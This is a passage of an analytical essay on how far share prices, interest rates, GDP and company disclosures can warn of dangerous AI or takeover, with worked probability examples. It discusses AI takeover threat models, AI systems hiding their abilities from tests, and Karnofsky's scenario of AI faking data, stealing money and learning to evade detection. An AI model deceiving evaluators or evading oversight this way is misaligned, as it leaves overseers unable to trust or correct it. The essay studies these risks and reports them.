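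Share prices are also a poor measure of danger, because nobody can collect a profit after a catastrophe. Suppose an AI company has a 60% chance of keeping its ordinary value, a 30% chance of becoming worth five times as much, and a 10% chance of becoming worthless because of an AI takeover. Its shares should sell for about 2.1 times their ordinary value. If the chance of takeover rises to 20% and the chance of the ordinary outcome falls to 50%, the price falls by only 5%. If the chance of the fivefold gain rises to 40% instead, the price rises by 19%. News that caused both increases would therefore raise the price, even though it doubled the chance of takeover.

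Interest rates are more promising in theory, because danger and prosperity should both raise them. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that people have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer soon or to die. In a simple version, the interest rate after inflation equals people's impatience, plus expected growth, plus the yearly risk of catastrophe. With 1% for impatience, 2% for growth and no risk of catastrophe, the rate is 3%. Adding a 10% risk of takeover over the next year, roughly Christiano's estimate, would raise a one-year rate to about 13%. Expecting growth of 30% instead of 2%, without the takeover risk, would raise it to 31%.

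Rates should therefore respond before anything happens, but only if lenders and borrowers expect it. A few worried researchers can't borrow enough to change the rate for everyone. Rates also rise for many other reasons. Blodget described them as "soaring" in October 2026, but American inflation had just come in higher than expected, which is enough to explain at least part of the rise. Even a rise that clearly came from AI wouldn't show whether lenders expected a boom or a disaster.

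### How reassuring is normal growth?

Suppose someone gives a 30% chance that dangerous general agents are less than two years away. They think there is a 70% chance that growth would look normal if the agents were that close, because of deployment lags, and a 95% chance if they weren't. Growth then turns out to be normal.

The chance that danger is near and growth looks normal is 0.30 × 0.70, or 0.21. The chance that danger is not near and growth looks normal is 0.70 × 0.95, or 0.665. So if growth looks normal, the chance that danger is near is 0.21 ÷ (0.21 + 0.665), or 24%. A year of ordinary statistics has lowered the chance by only six percentage points, from 30%.

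Unusually fast growth would have raised the 30% to 72%. The middle row of the table shows this case, and the other rows show how people with different theories would update the same 30%.

| Chance that growth looks normal if danger is near | Chance of danger after normal growth | Chance of danger after fast growth |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (strong economy-first view) | 8% | 87% |
| 70% | 24% | 72% |
| 95% (strong danger-first view) | 30% | 30% |

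Someone confident that broad automation will come first can find normal growth very reassuring, while someone confident that dangerous agents will come first learns nothing from it. Both are reasoning correctly from their assumptions, so GDP figures can't settle their disagreement.

Repeating the calculation every quarter would also be a mistake. If slow adoption is hiding AI's effect in the first quarter, it is probably still hiding it in the fourth, so the later quarters add much less evidence. Treating four normal quarters as independent evidence would lower the 30% to 11%, which is too low.

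### When would a sign come, and of what?

If narrow tools transformed the economy, they would produce plenty of signs, probably years before any dangerous general agent appeared. Revenue would rise first, then hiring would change, and then productivity. Those signs would mostly concern jobs and people misusing powerful tools. They would warn of a takeover only if general agents followed, and a government that had spent years dealing with unemployment might not be looking for signs of a takeover.

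If the largest gains need general agents, and these agents arrive suddenly, the economic signs will come late, after a flat stretch like the one in the twenty-step workflow described earlier. Revenue might give some warning, because customers would start paying for the new agents within months, but GDP would probably give none. Revenue would at least help identify the right systems to watch, because the agents that firms were buying would be the ones that might become dangerous.

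If Jones is right that weak links delay the benefits of AI but not the harm, GDP could stay on trend until the day of an attack on the power grid. The signs to look for would be in individual industries. For example, a collapse in the price of finding security holes in software would be a useful warning, even if software were too small a part of the economy to affect GDP.

Private automation of AI research would be even harder to detect. Trammell thinks economic indicators would lag furthest behind if a software explosion came first and affected the rest of the economy later. Revenue could even fall while research sped up. Suppose a company uses half of its chips to serve customers and half for research, then shifts to a quarter for customers and three-quarters for research. Research gets 50% more chips, and revenue falls by half unless prices rise. Investors might think the company was in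 trouble. Heavy spending on chips with little revenue would be a clue, but it would look the same in an ordinary investment bubble.

### When automation is the danger

In the remaining case, people lose control through automation itself, without any agent having to seize it. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that companies and governments have served people's interests partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. That need weakens as AI fills these roles. Companies that profit from automation can also use the money to lobby against limits on it, which reinforces the process.

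For example, suppose a government taxes wages at 30% and income from capital at 20%. If wages make up 60% of national income, taxes on them provide 69% of its revenue. If automation cuts wages to 10% of national income, that share falls to 14%. The government would then depend mostly on the owners of machines for revenue, and it could cope financially if the population stopped working.

People could still vote, and many would own shares. Norway's government earns a lot from oil and still answers to its voters, though the governments of many other oil-rich countries do not. So people can lose economic importance without losing political power, but they then depend more on laws and institutions that others may want to change.

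In this case the signs come early, perhaps by decades. Wages shrink as a share of income, and fewer people have jobs that anyone needs them to do. But output and share prices rise at the same time, so statistics that ought to worry people would also look like success. The point of no return depends most on whether people could still reverse the decisions they have handed over, and no official statistic measures that.

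### Would anyone act on a warning?

In July 2026, more than 200 economists and others published a statement called "We Must Act Now", according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications*. The first signatories included 16 Nobel laureates, and nearly 2,000 people had soon signed. They wrote that AI may become "radically more powerful" within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. They called on economists, governments and technology leaders to study this and to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer AI towards complementing people.

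The economists didn't wait for GDP to change, which suggests that experts can take a forecast seriously without statistical proof. But the only specific risk they named was large-scale job displacement, and the statement doesn't mention AI taking control from people. Axios points out that it is also vague enough for people who disagree about policy to sign.

The economist John Cochrane objected that the signatories wanted policymakers to act "before they have any idea what they're doing", and was glad that nobody had steered the development of the steam engine. Daron Acemoglu, who signed, replied that companies were already steering AI towards replacing people. Cochrane's objection is a fair argument against detailed rules for an economy that nobody can predict, but a less convincing reason to wait for clear evidence, because waiting leaves less time to act.

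Suppose growth starts to rise in January 2028. The first figures come out in late April, and it takes until late October to see two more quarters of fast growth and rule out a fluke. A legislature then needs 18 months to pass a law, and a regulator needs a year to put it into effect. The rules start in April 2031, more than three years after growth began to rise and so after the three years in Davidson's best-known forecast have passed.

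A disaster might get a faster response than an economic statistic. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *Will there be warning shots?*, doubt that this would help much, for three reasons. Early incidents may be ambiguous, because the damage an AI system does isn't proportional to how close it is to superintelligence. A clear disaster would probably involve a system weaker than a superintelligence, so people might draw the wrong lesson. After an AI-assisted biological attack, for example, companies could say they must hurry to build AI that defends against pandemics. And people often respond badly to shocks. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that governments didn't ban the riskiest research on viruses even though COVID might have escaped from a laboratory.

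The break-ins of 2026 fit the first of these doubts fairly well. They were real attacks, but they happened during tests and did limited harm, so people could describe them either as alarming or as configuration mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares do accept that a minor disaster could lead to strong action if people in government had already prepared for it. Their example is the Iraq war, which some American officials had wanted before the attacks of September 2001 gave them the opportunity.

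Companies could also train AI systems in ways that hide the warning signs. In Cold Takes' *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, Holden Karnofsky imagines AI systems that fake research data and steal money. Their developers penalise this behaviour whenever they find it, and recorded incidents plummet, partly because the systems have learned to avoid being caught. Suppose there are 100 incidents a year and people discover half of them. After the new training there are 60, and people discover a tenth. Recorded incidents have fallen by 88%, from 50 to 6, but actual incidents have fallen by only 40%.

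### Testing AI directly

Governments could test what AI can do instead of waiting for its effects on the economy. Suppose a good set of tests would give an alarming result 90% of the time if danger were near and 30% of the time if it weren't. For the same person with a 30% estimate that danger is near, an alarming result would raise the estimate to 56%. A reassuring result would lower it to 6%, compared with 24% after a year of normal GDP growth.

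That depends on the tests covering the right abilities and the AI performing as well as it can. If there is a 40% chance that a dangerous system would hide its abilities or that the tests would miss them, a reassuring result lowers the estimate only to 20%. Tests also take place shortly before release at the earliest, and by then a company might have been using the model for its own research for months.

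Disclosure from inside AI companies fills some of this gap. METR finished its eleven weeks at Anthropic in October and published the results on 5 November, sooner than most economic data could have shown anything. Cotra reports that Anthropic also told investors, in the prospectus for its share sale, that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI. Investors who read only the revenue figures would have formed a very different impression of the company.

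These disclosures still depend heavily on the company. METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, as Lorica notes, and no law required Anthropic to give it any access. In May, METR had criticised an earlier Anthropic report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. A company that reports only whether AI has replaced its researchers could miss most of that acceleration.

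Regular reports would need more detail than that. Epoch AI has proposed a list of the tasks in AI research, like the O\*NET database of ordinary jobs, so that outsiders can follow which ones AI has taken over. Companies could also report how many chips they use for research and how many for customers, which would show the shift between the two that doesn't appear in revenue figures.

Even detailed disclosure leaves room for judgement. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concluded from METR's findings that full automation of AI research is much closer than he had thought, but raised his estimate of an intelligence explosion only moderately, because he thought a shortage of chips for experiments could still slow progress later. Unlike the GDP figures, METR's findings were about the feedback loop itself, and they came while companies and governments could still decide how fast to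 let it run.
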